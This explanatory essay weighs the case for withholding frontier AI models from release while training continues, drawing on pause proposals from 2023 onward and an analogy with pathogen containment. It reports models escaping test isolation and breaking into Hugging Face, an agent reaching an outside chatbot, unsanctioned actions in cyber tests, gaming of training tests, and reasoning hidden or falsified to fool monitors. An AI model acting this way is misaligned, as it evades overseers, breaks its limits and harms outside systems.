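# Pausing the Release of Frontier AI While Development Continues: The Case For and Against

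## What does it mean to pause deployment but not development?

Under a release pause, an AI company withholds a new model from the public, for a set time or until the model meets stated conditions, while it continues training and testing. The proposal concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies that build them include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Supporters sometimes compare a release pause to research on dangerous pathogens, which scientists may study in a containment laboratory but may not take outside.

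By late 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models, according to Faisal (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...*. Faisal summarizes an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The first two options would pause release, while the third would pause development. Development covers training, modifying and testing a model, but not putting it to use.

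Much of the debate concerns two kinds of harm. Misuse is deliberate harm that a person does with a model's help, such as a cyberattack. Loss of control means that a model acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that misuse depends on the safeguards developers install and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train the model, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

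### From training to open weights

Suppose a company is building a new model. Training produces the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds. Only the company's researchers can use the model at this stage, so outsiders cannot misuse it unless they steal the weights. But the company could already lose control of it. In reinforcement learning, a method that has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, the model takes many actions that no person checks individually. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes one such case from September 2026. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) exploited a faulty network setting in its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and the job stopped about two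 and a half hours later. OpenAI now has a central system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This step is the easiest to reverse, because a developer can halt a training run and delete the weights.

Evaluation overlaps with training. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that companies' policies provide for tests during training, before deployment and after it. Staff and, for some models, outside testers use the model in these evaluations. They may switch off some of its safeguards to see everything it can do. This adds risk, because the model could break into outside systems during a test, and ending the test would not undo the break-in. OpenAI recounts in *Democratic governance of frontier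 AI, part II* that its models, running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test, got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed evaluations in which models reached real organisations, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

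With internal deployment, employees start using the model for real work, including AI research. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI's staff-use models can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, and that OpenAI regards the move out of isolation as a large change in risk. A badly behaved model could now damage the systems the company runs on, and an employee could misuse the model. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that internal users may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions. Practice varies, and OpenAI says it gives staff-use models the same filters against cyber and biological misuse as public ones. A company can quickly withdraw a model from its employees, but the code the model wrote stays in use until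 somebody replaces it, and so do any newer models it helped to train.

With limited access, selected outsiders use the model subject to conditions, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI runs two such schemes for vetted users, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. The new danger is that a user lies to pass the vetting or shares a password. The developer can close an account and can usually see what the account holder did.

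Public release makes the model available to anyone who signs up, pays or downloads it. The usual forms are a product such as a chatbot and an application programming interface (API), through which customers' own software sends requests to the model. Large numbers of people can now use the model for purposes the developer did not foresee. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes existing methods for anticipating misuse as immature and observes that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Public access is still partly reversible, since the provider can ban users, limit their requests or shut the service down. However, the provider cannot recall outputs people have already received, or easily take back what a competitor has gained through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

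A developer cannot undo the release of open weights. Anyone can download and copy them, remove the safety controls and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. The practical limit is hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in total. Smaller models derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's work could run on a personal computer. So even when anyone can download a model, few people may be able to run it at first.

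Release therefore affects misuse more directly than loss of control. Each wider stage of release adds people who might misuse the model, and withholding it excludes nearly all of them, leaving employees and anyone who steals it. But a model can escape its developers' control before outsiders have heard of it, and inside the company it may have more power over important systems than a customer would give it. Release adds to this risk by increasing the number of copies running and the range of situations they encounter, but pausing release does not reduce the risk from internal use.

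### Solaiman's gradient

People often describe release as a choice between open and closed. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, replaced that choice with a scale of six levels, on the basis of systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The levels in Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, run as follows:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer, or outside one group within it, can use any part of the system.
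2. Gradual or staged: the developer widens access in steps and studies the risks in between, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019.
3. Hosted: outsiders use the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers.
4. Cloud-based or API: outsiders' programs can query the model, and sometimes adapt it, while the developer tracks what they do.
5. Downloadable: users receive the weights but perhaps not the training data.
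6. Fully open: everything is available, including data and code.

A developer also has to decide whether to gate access, which means choosing who can use the model, whether it is hosted, offered through an API or downloadable. Gating works well on the developer's own servers, where it can revoke access. Solaiman considers it unreliable for downloads, because people pass files on to colleagues. A leak can also quickly remove the distinction between these levels. Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

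The gradient's main limitation for a release pause is that it measures only outside access. A model in training, a model under test and a model that thousands of employees rely on every day would all count as fully closed.

### Why "deployment" is ambiguous

Frontier models can be deployed months before they are released, whereas in ordinary software the two often happen together. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The study defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same definition and distinguish internal deployment from development by noting that an internally deployed model is already functioning, performing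 tasks and generating value. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

A promise to "pause deployment" can therefore mean two different things. If deployment means public release, the company can still use the model internally to work on its code, its business strategy and the design of the next model. If deployment includes internal use, the model has to stay in the test environment. The difference also matters in law. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release. The usual proposal to pause deployment but not development would pause only public release, so "release pause"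 is a clearer name for it.

### Four versions of a release pause

The simplest version is a fixed delay, in which the developer waits, say, six months after finishing a model before releasing it. Everyone can see whether the developer has kept to the date. But the delay is the same length whether testers find nothing or find something alarming.

A developer can instead hold the model until it passes checks, such as a set of evaluations or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the company does not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Such a delay may last a week or be permanent. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of one model over safety concerns, as the Otago Daily Times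 reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

Limited access can be a stage before public release or an arrangement with no planned end. Anthropic chose limited access for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. This approach pauses release only for the public, since selected users already have access to the model.

Under permanent internal use, the developer never releases the model, though it may sell things the model helped make. Safe Superintelligence may be heading this way. The company says it has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will very likely keep every earlier system to itself.

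| Policy | Does training continue? | Who can use the new model? | What ends the restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Yes | Staff | A date |
| Delay until the model passes checks | Yes | Staff and testers | Passing the checks |
| Limited access | Yes | Staff and selected outsiders | A decision to widen access |
| Permanent internal use | Yes | Staff | Nothing |
| Training pause | No, or only in part | Depends on the policy; older models can stay on sale | A date, or evidence that training is safe |
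| Iterative deployment | Yes | The public, after ordinary testing | No lasting restriction |

Iterative deployment, in the last row, is the policy of releasing successive models to the public so that developers and society learn from each. Developers who follow it also test their models before launch, so it can be somewhat hard to distinguish from a short release pause. A few weeks of routine testing would not normally count as a pause, but holding back a finished model that the company could be selling would.

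A training pause, by contrast, restricts development. One example is OpenAI's pause in August 2026, which followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, describes both. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, regardless of plans for release. Constellation Research, in *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, quoted the company's terms, which were two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued. Others want a much broader halt, including Lifland (2026), who calls in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for a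 pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

Another proposal, a waiting period, fits neither category. It would bar a developer from using a model to help build a more capable one for a set time after training. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei has suggested writing a waiting period into law, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days (Patel, 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*). Anthropic has adopted a trial version of 14 days (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The rule restricts one internal use of the model and need not delay its release. Patel would go further, to nearly the opposite of a release pause, by requiring the developer to make the model publicly available for at least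 90 days before using it to build a successor.

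## Who has proposed this, and for what reasons?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who writes about AI, and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian Member of Parliament, made an early version of the proposal in February 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Microsoft had just added a chatbot, known internally as Sydney, to its Bing search engine. Sydney had talked of harming and blackmailing users and pressed a New York Times reporter to divorce his wife.

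Rempel Garner and Marcus, in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, described three ways to proceed. Governments could keep the status quo and trust the companies to regulate themselves. They could ban research on such systems, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had recently urged, arguing that AI threatened humanity's existence. Or they could allow controlled research but pause large-scale deployment, such as the rapid launch of an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of customers, until an effective safety framework was in place.

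They chose the third option. They argued that the status quo had already failed with social media, because large technology companies often disregard the consequences of their products and governments act too late. A ban on research, they said, would go too far and might prevent advances in science and medicine.

Microsoft's behaviour was part of their case. In 2016 the company had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, when it began producing racist abuse. By 2023 Microsoft was competing with Google, and Rempel Garner and Marcus thought this was pushing both companies to release poorly vetted products. Disturbing incidents with Sydney had occurred months before the formal launch, and Microsoft probably knew about them. If so, more testing would not have helped much, because the early trials had already exposed the problem and nobody outside Microsoft had the power to stop the launch.

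### The comparison with clinical trials

Rempel Garner and Marcus took their main precedent from medicine. A new drug goes to a small group of people and then to larger groups, and it advances only when regulators have enough evidence to believe it is safe. They cited thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, as an example of the harm that loose oversight can allow. They also pointed to the ethics boards that vet publicly funded research affecting people, and suggested that companies running chatbots should perhaps face similar review, since chatbots had proved able to manipulate users.

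Marcus brought the comparison to the US Senate in May 2023, when he asked for a federal agency that, like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), could review systems before widespread deployment and recall any that proved faulty, as Fox News reported in *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing*. Marcus (2023) then detailed the procedure in *Replies to Senate Queries*. A company planning a large-scale deployment would have to submit a safety case. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or further safeguards. The regulator would weigh risks against benefits, and audits would continue after launch. Small deployments for research would need little more than registration.

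The size of the deployment therefore determines how much scrutiny a system gets. That made sense for chatbots, whose effects depended on how many people talked to them. But a company could presumably use a very capable model only among its own staff and face few requirements.

The comparison with drug testing supports a staged release better than it supports keeping a model in the laboratory until it is finished, because drugs leave the laboratory early and people take them during the trials. The risks also fall on different people. Side effects fall mainly on trial participants, who volunteered, whereas the victims of a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign usually haven't agreed to the risk.

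Small trials are also unlikely to include the rare user with bad intentions. Suppose one person in 100,000 would try to use a model for an attack. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a launch to 100 million people would reach about 1,000 of them. Drug regulators have a similar problem with rare side effects and keep monitoring drugs after approval, as Marcus wanted AI regulators to do with models. AI testers can also simulate attacks, but the result then depends on their skill.

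### Variants from spring 2023

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, made a similar proposal in a talk shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. They said the AI safety experts they had consulted wanted, above all, a selective slowdown in public deployment, while research could continue. Harris likened releasing AI systems to testing nuclear weapons above ground, and argued that people should presume the systems unsafe until their makers proved otherwise. The Center's summary of the talk, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), also puts the burden of proof on the makers of AI rather than on citizens.

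Their main reason for acting before release was what they called entanglement. Social media spread before people understood its effects. Children's friendships, journalism and elections then came to depend on it, which made it hard to regulate. AI was spreading faster. By their figures, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, and ChatGPT took two months. If society was going to depend on chatbots in the same way, it would be easiest to set conditions before that happened.

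Harris and Raskin also answered the worry that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. They said that reckless deployment would weaken American society, and that Chinese developers relied heavily on models that American companies had made public. As an example, they cited a Meta language model that somebody leaked within days, although the company had tried to restrict it to researchers. Harris said American companies could do their research as fast as they liked and still keep their lead, provided they deployed less. The Meta leak is better evidence for guarding a model's weights than for withholding a chatbot, since it gave rivals the model itself.

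The talk persuaded Hilary Sutcliffe, a writer on AI governance, to ask for more. She called for an immediate product recall in *Large language models don't need a pause on research* (Sutcliffe, 2023). Companies would take down the chatbots they had launched until they could show that the software was safe. Meanwhile, a global coalition of citizens, academics, regulators and businesses would agree on what was acceptable. She compared this with Toyota's recall of 8.1 million cars, which had cost $3.2 billion, and thought that switching off software from three companies would be simple and cheap because they were not yet making money from it. That was plausible for chatbots on the companies' own servers, but a recall could not have worked for the leaked Meta model, which strangers had already copied.

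Adam Frank, an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester, argued for pausing the public release of AI but not research. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of OpenAI's GPT models.

### The open letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known proposal of that spring, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This was nearly the opposite of a release pause, because it applied to training rather than release. It proposed that developers and independent experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. More than 1,100 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and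 Stuart Russell, had signed by the time the philosophy site Daily Nous printed the text in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*.

The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. Companies could have kept adding GPT-4 to their products while nobody trained a successor. Under Rempel Garner and Marcus's plan, they could have trained the successor but not released it to the public. Rempel Garner and Marcus had cited drug trials as a precedent, while the institute cited the scientists who halted recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference drew up safety rules for them.

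Marcus signed the letter anyway, and so did Frank. On the day it appeared, Marcus asked how anyone would know which systems were more powerful than GPT-4 when OpenAI had not published that model's details. He later wrote in *I am not afraid of robots* that he had signed reluctantly and would have preferred his own proposed moratorium, which covered wide deployment but not research. He told Marketplace in *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023) that he signed because he was worried about misinformation, which he expected to make the 2024 election a "train wreck". Signing the letter is therefore weak evidence that someone thought training was the main danger.

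The letter's signatories wanted companies to develop powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive. The magazine Reason (2023) objected that this required nearly perfect foresight. A release pause faces some of the same difficulty, since any check before launch is a prediction about what millions of people will do with the model afterwards. But it requires less foresight than the letter did, because testers can examine a finished model, while somebody deciding whether to permit training has to guess at the abilities of a model that does not exist yet.

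### The debate inside the companies in 2026

For three years, until 2026, most of the people who argued for a release pause worked outside the leading companies. Axios reported that Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). By August, Axios reported, Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of another model that the company had no plans to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The US government also restricted access. Constantin reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026).

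The Axios report of 24 November, by Mills, was about whether to make such arrangements the rule or stop training new models altogether. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Allen (2026) gave more detail on the compromise, under which the companies would sell narrower products for business, science and mathematics. These products would use the strongest models without giving customers wide access to everything those models could do. Both companies had done something similar when they first released their most capable cybersecurity models.

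Staff doubted that the newest models were fit for release, partly because more capable models are better at gaming the tests used in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety restrictions when that raises their score. Researchers used to catch much of this behaviour by reading the reasoning a model wrote out before it acted. But Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced misleading versions of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

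Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others disagreed and wanted training to stop. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that management would put profits first. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson was more sceptical of the internal-only option, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

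Mills's sources established that the debate was happening but not how many employees held each view. Employees' public statements mostly concern the speed of development. More than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies, including co-founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed one asking the US government to back an international effort that Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* compared to building a pause button. Employees' opinions have some influence on management. In *AI's rebellion phase*, Fried and Mills (2026) described a small group of elite researchers whom the companies need to build better models. They wrote that executives would have to win these researchers' agreement to any deal between the companies or with the government.

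Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) collected responses from politicians and activists, who divided along similar lines. Neera Tanden, a former White House adviser, wrote that companies should not release a technology no one can control. The activist Melanie D'Arrigo wanted them to shut it down. Tanden's principle is hard to dispute, but a model no one can control is also dangerous inside the company.

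### The argument in premises

The people who proposed a release pause gave different reasons at different times, but most versions rest on something like the following argument:

1. The harm that a model does grows with the number of people who can use it.
2. Release is hard to reverse.
3. Continued research brings benefits, including knowledge of how to make models safe.
4. Checks can distinguish models that are safe to release from models that are not.

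Therefore, developers should continue their research but withhold each model from the public until it passes the checks.

The 2023 authors argued most fully that wider use leads to more harm. Rempel Garner and Marcus wrote that "with greater adoption comes greater risk", and gave examples. A science fiction publisher had suspended submissions because machine-written stories were overwhelming it, and colleges were struggling with plagiarism. Harris and Raskin added that Snapchat had made a chatbot available to children, and that Raskin, posing as a 13-year-old girl, had received cheerful advice from it about a trip with a man 18 years older.

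They disagreed about whether release is hard to reverse. Harris and Raskin argued that it is, citing entanglement and the Meta leak. Sutcliffe's proposal assumed the opposite, because a recall works only if a company can take its product back. Marcus also wanted his agency to be able to recall faulty systems. The disagreement matters because a recall is the obvious alternative to a pause. If companies could withdraw a model quickly and completely, there would be less reason to delay its release. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for models with open weights, which companies can't recall once others have downloaded them.

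Rempel Garner and Marcus gave reasons to expect continued research to benefit science and medicine, but they assumed, without explaining why, that it would also make models safer. Harris and Raskin complained that people building AI outnumbered safety researchers by 30 to one, and research in that proportion could increase a model's abilities much faster than anyone's understanding of it. Marcus came closest to addressing this problem when he asked for public funding for AI that could reason about human values. But he also told the senators that generative AI systems were a poor foundation for such work, and those were the systems the companies were building.

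Nobody in 2023 said much in defence of the checks. The comparison with medicine made them seem feasible because drug regulators can tell most safe drugs from unsafe ones, but those regulators have had decades of practice and a fairly settled idea of what counts as evidence. Marcus admitted in his replies to the Senate that no one really knew how the AI systems of the time worked or could precisely predict what they would do. A safety case would therefore have been hard to write, and his proposal may have amounted to a pause with no clear end. By November 2026 there was a more specific doubt, that a model able to mislead its testers may pass a check it should fail.

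The argument also requires that a model do little harm while it stays inside the company, an assumption missing from the list. The 2023 authors hardly discussed this assumption. The comparison with a containment laboratory for pathogens more or less assumes it, and Anthropic's spokesperson denied it.

### How the feared harms have changed

In early 2023, people worried mostly about harms from ordinary use on a large scale: misinformation, plagiarism, scams, and emotional manipulation. Harris and Raskin told their audience that they had not come to discuss AI systems improving themselves and escaping human control, although they considered it a real concern. They did mention automated hacking and biological weapons, and Sutcliffe mentioned nerve gas, but these were predictions about where the technology was heading. The examples of actual damage were milder.

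By 2026, companies and researchers were reporting some of the dangers that people had predicted. Anthropic's Logan Graham said that Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities that even the best human specialists would struggle to find, and write the code to exploit them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Stanford researchers had used AI to create a synthetic virus. It also reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. Among other things, the models tried to set up false personas online and to plant harmful code in an open-source project. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI cited such developments as a reason for rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, when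 many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

If a company cuts a chatbot's users by a factor of a thousand, it cuts the spam and plagiarism by roughly as much. With a model that could help one person carry out a devastating cyberattack, the total number of users matters less than whether any of them is a capable attacker. That is a good reason to vet users, and it makes the case for withholding a model until its safeguards work stronger than it was in 2023. But the unsanctioned actions that the AI Security Institute recorded and the break-in at Hugging Face both happened in tests, during the research that Rempel Garner and Marcus had wanted to protect.

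## Is an unreleased AI model like a pathogen in a containment laboratory?

Few people object when scientists study Ebola in a sealed laboratory. Supporters of a release pause want a similar arrangement for frontier models, with developers studying them without releasing them. Anthropic drew on the same comparison when it based its first set of safety levels on those of microbiology. But the comparison supports a release pause only if barriers contain a model about as well as they contain a virus, and if what researchers learn justifies the risk of having the hazard at all. Biologists have argued about both points for years.

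### The four biosafety levels

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish a manual that sorts laboratory work into four biosafety levels. Many other countries use a similar scale. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more:

- Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, such as harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli*. Staff work at an open bench, wash their hands and keep food out of the room.
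- Level 2 is for microbes that cause disease of moderate severity, such as salmonella. Staff restrict entry and use a ventilated cabinet for any step that could throw droplets into the air.
- Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone inhales them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Two sets of self-closing doors separate the laboratory from the corridor, and fans draw air inward so that it does not leak out.
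- Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola that threaten life and often have no vaccine or treatment. Staff wear suits with their own air supply, or work through gloves built into a sealed cabinet, and the laboratory filters its exhaust air and sterilises its waste.

Researchers set the containment level before the work begins, based on the microbe and what they plan to do with it. The work produces knowledge, diagnostic tests and vaccines, some of which contain a weakened strain, but no level is a step towards releasing the microbe itself. The comparison therefore fits permanent internal use, where a company sells only what its model helped to make, better than it fits the usual proposal to hold a model until it passes its checks.

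### What became of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled loosely on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave a would-be weapon maker little information beyond what a search engine could provide. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to define each higher level by the time it built models at the level below.

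These levels set conditions on developing models as well as releasing them. Anthropic, which adapted them from the biosafety levels, distinguished the risks of deploying a model from the risks of possessing it, including theft and escape during internal use. It committed not to train a model unless adequate safeguards were in place.

The scheme then loosened in stages. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the meaning of "ASL" from a class of models to a set of safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the next level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy.

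Under version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, the levels remain only as names for the protections on existing models. For more capable future models, Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is low. Biosafety officers can use a fixed list because a microbe's dangers are usually already documented. Doctors have recorded what tuberculosis does to people, for example, and its effects will be much the same next year. A new AI model may be far better than the last one at hacking but hardly better at chemistry, and its developer finds this out by testing it.

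Competition was another reason for the rewrite. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company therefore stopped promising to meet its most ambitious standards regardless of what rivals did. Biosafety has no equivalent exemption, so a laboratory may not relax its containment because a laboratory abroad has weaker controls.

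GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, cautiously welcomed the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought being honest about constraints was better than making commitments that Anthropic would not keep. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and it noted that Anthropic's new public risk reports still relied largely on self-reporting.

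### The two hazards compared

| | Pathogen in a containment laboratory | Unreleased frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone copy it? | Yes, by growing it from a sample, which takes skill and equipment | Yes, exactly and quickly, because the weights are a computer file; running the copy takes costly hardware |
| Does it act on its own initiative? | No; it spreads through air, spills, needles and infected staff | Yes, when it works as an agent; it can look for ways around a restriction |
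| Do people know its dangers in advance? | Mostly, for natural pathogens; much less for altered ones | Only in part; developers discover many abilities by testing the finished model |
| Is it useful outside the laboratory? | Hardly ever in its dangerous form | Yes; the same abilities serve customers and attackers |
| Who inspects the laboratory? | Its own biosafety committee and, for the most dangerous agents in the US, federal inspectors | Mostly the developer, with some outside testers |
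| Can staff detect and reverse an escape? | Often only after someone falls ill; quarantine can stop some outbreaks but not others | Often quickly, from logs, while the model runs on the developer's servers; nobody can recall stolen weights |

The most serious difference for containment is that an AI model can search for a way out. A virus can drift through a broken filter but doesn't look for one, so engineers can list the physical routes out and block each of them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test found a route their developers had not blocked. A barrier built against accidents may fail against a model that searches for gaps, and each new generation of models will probably be better at searching.

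The model's usefulness matters nearly as much, because it makes a company less willing to contain it. An AI company gives up revenue for every month it holds back a model it could sell, whereas a laboratory loses no money by keeping Ebola in the freezer. The company also wants to use the model itself. AI companies give unreleased models access to the code and infrastructure the companies depend on, while a level 4 laboratory does not rely on a virus to run its ventilation system.

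In other respects a model is easier to contain than a pathogen. Its developer can record everything it does, whereas a laboratory infection can go unnoticed for days because the worker feels well. The developer can also stop the model within seconds and repeat an experiment thousands of times without making anyone ill. These advantages last only while the model stays on machines that the developer controls.

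### Manheim's objection and the replies

In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that the whole comparison is misleading. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and are heavily researched. AI could be turned against bodies too, but also against computer systems, infrastructure, markets, courts and governments, most of which were not designed to withstand such an attack. Societies also know roughly what to do about an outbreak, he says, while their plans for an AI disaster are almost entirely theoretical.

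He adds that researchers who handle pathogens generally accept safety rules because the rules protect them personally. An AI researcher who runs a careless experiment is in no special danger from it, and so has one less reason than a biologist to be careful.

Some of Manheim's contrasts are out of date. He wrote that no body collected reports of AI incidents, but California has since required large developers to report serious ones to the state. Readers also disputed his account of biology when he published it. One pointed out that pathogens can attack crops and ecosystems. Another doubted that any immunologist would call the immune system well understood, because an immunologist would, if asked whether a new vaccine might make the body attack itself, say to run laboratory tests and then trials. Manheim replied that this was the difference he meant. In his view, biologists know which tests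 would settle the question, even if the tests are expensive, but AI developers cannot verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and they learn little about later misuse by doing so.

That reply is a problem for supporters of a release pause, because if only deployment can reveal whether a model is safe, testing inside the company can't produce the evidence needed to end the pause. Manheim probably overstates the point, since developers find many dangerous abilities before release, but showing that none remain is harder.

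A third commenter rejected judging an analogy by adding up likenesses and differences, because an analogy is good or bad only for a particular point. For example, two people may have nearly identical hearts but quite different tastes in films. Manheim partly agreed. He accepted the claim that COVID-19 shows the need to intervene early against something that grows exponentially, but he strongly opposed the general claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens.

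The commenter's approach seems better, and it weakens the case for a release pause. Supporters of the pause need the comparison to show that a hazard will stay where researchers put it and that little is lost by keeping it there, but these are two of the points on which models and pathogens differ most. The comparison better supports a narrower claim, that people may reasonably study something they would not release to the public.

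### How often pathogens have escaped

Pathogens have escaped from laboratories many times, even though they cannot plan an escape. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox, ten months after the world's last natural case. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died on 11 September and remains the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother caught it and survived, and Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, killed himself. An official inquiry suspected that the virus had travelled through a service duct, but nobody has established the route.

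The following year, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, killed 774 people before the epidemic ended in July 2003. Over the next ten months, researchers caught it in laboratories in three places:

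- In Singapore, in September 2003, a doctoral student became infected while working on West Nile virus, because SARS virus had contaminated the samples.
- In Taipei, in December 2003, a scientist apparently caught it while cleaning up spilled waste in a level 4 laboratory. He flew to Singapore and back before he felt ill, but infected nobody.
- In Beijing, in the spring of 2004, two researchers at the national virology institute fell ill. One infected her mother, who died, and a nurse who had cared for her. The outbreak reached nine cases, and the authorities quarantined hundreds of people.

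In the Beijing case, scientists treated the virus to inactivate it and then handled it in an ordinary laboratory, believing that the treatment had worked without having checked it properly. A release pause carries a similar risk if the AI company relies on a flawed evaluation to move a model from an isolated test environment to its staff, or from its staff to the public.

The damage from an escape depends heavily on what gets out, so a long run of small escapes is poor evidence about the worst case, in biology or in AI. Quarantine stopped SARS because patients mostly became infectious after they had symptoms, but influenza is much harder to stop. The strain behind the 1977 influenza pandemic had circulated in the 1950s, and according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the leading explanations for its return are a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial. The same chapter cites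 a 2024 study of expert opinion on COVID-19, in which most experts thought a natural origin likely but roughly a fifth put the probability of some other origin above 50%.

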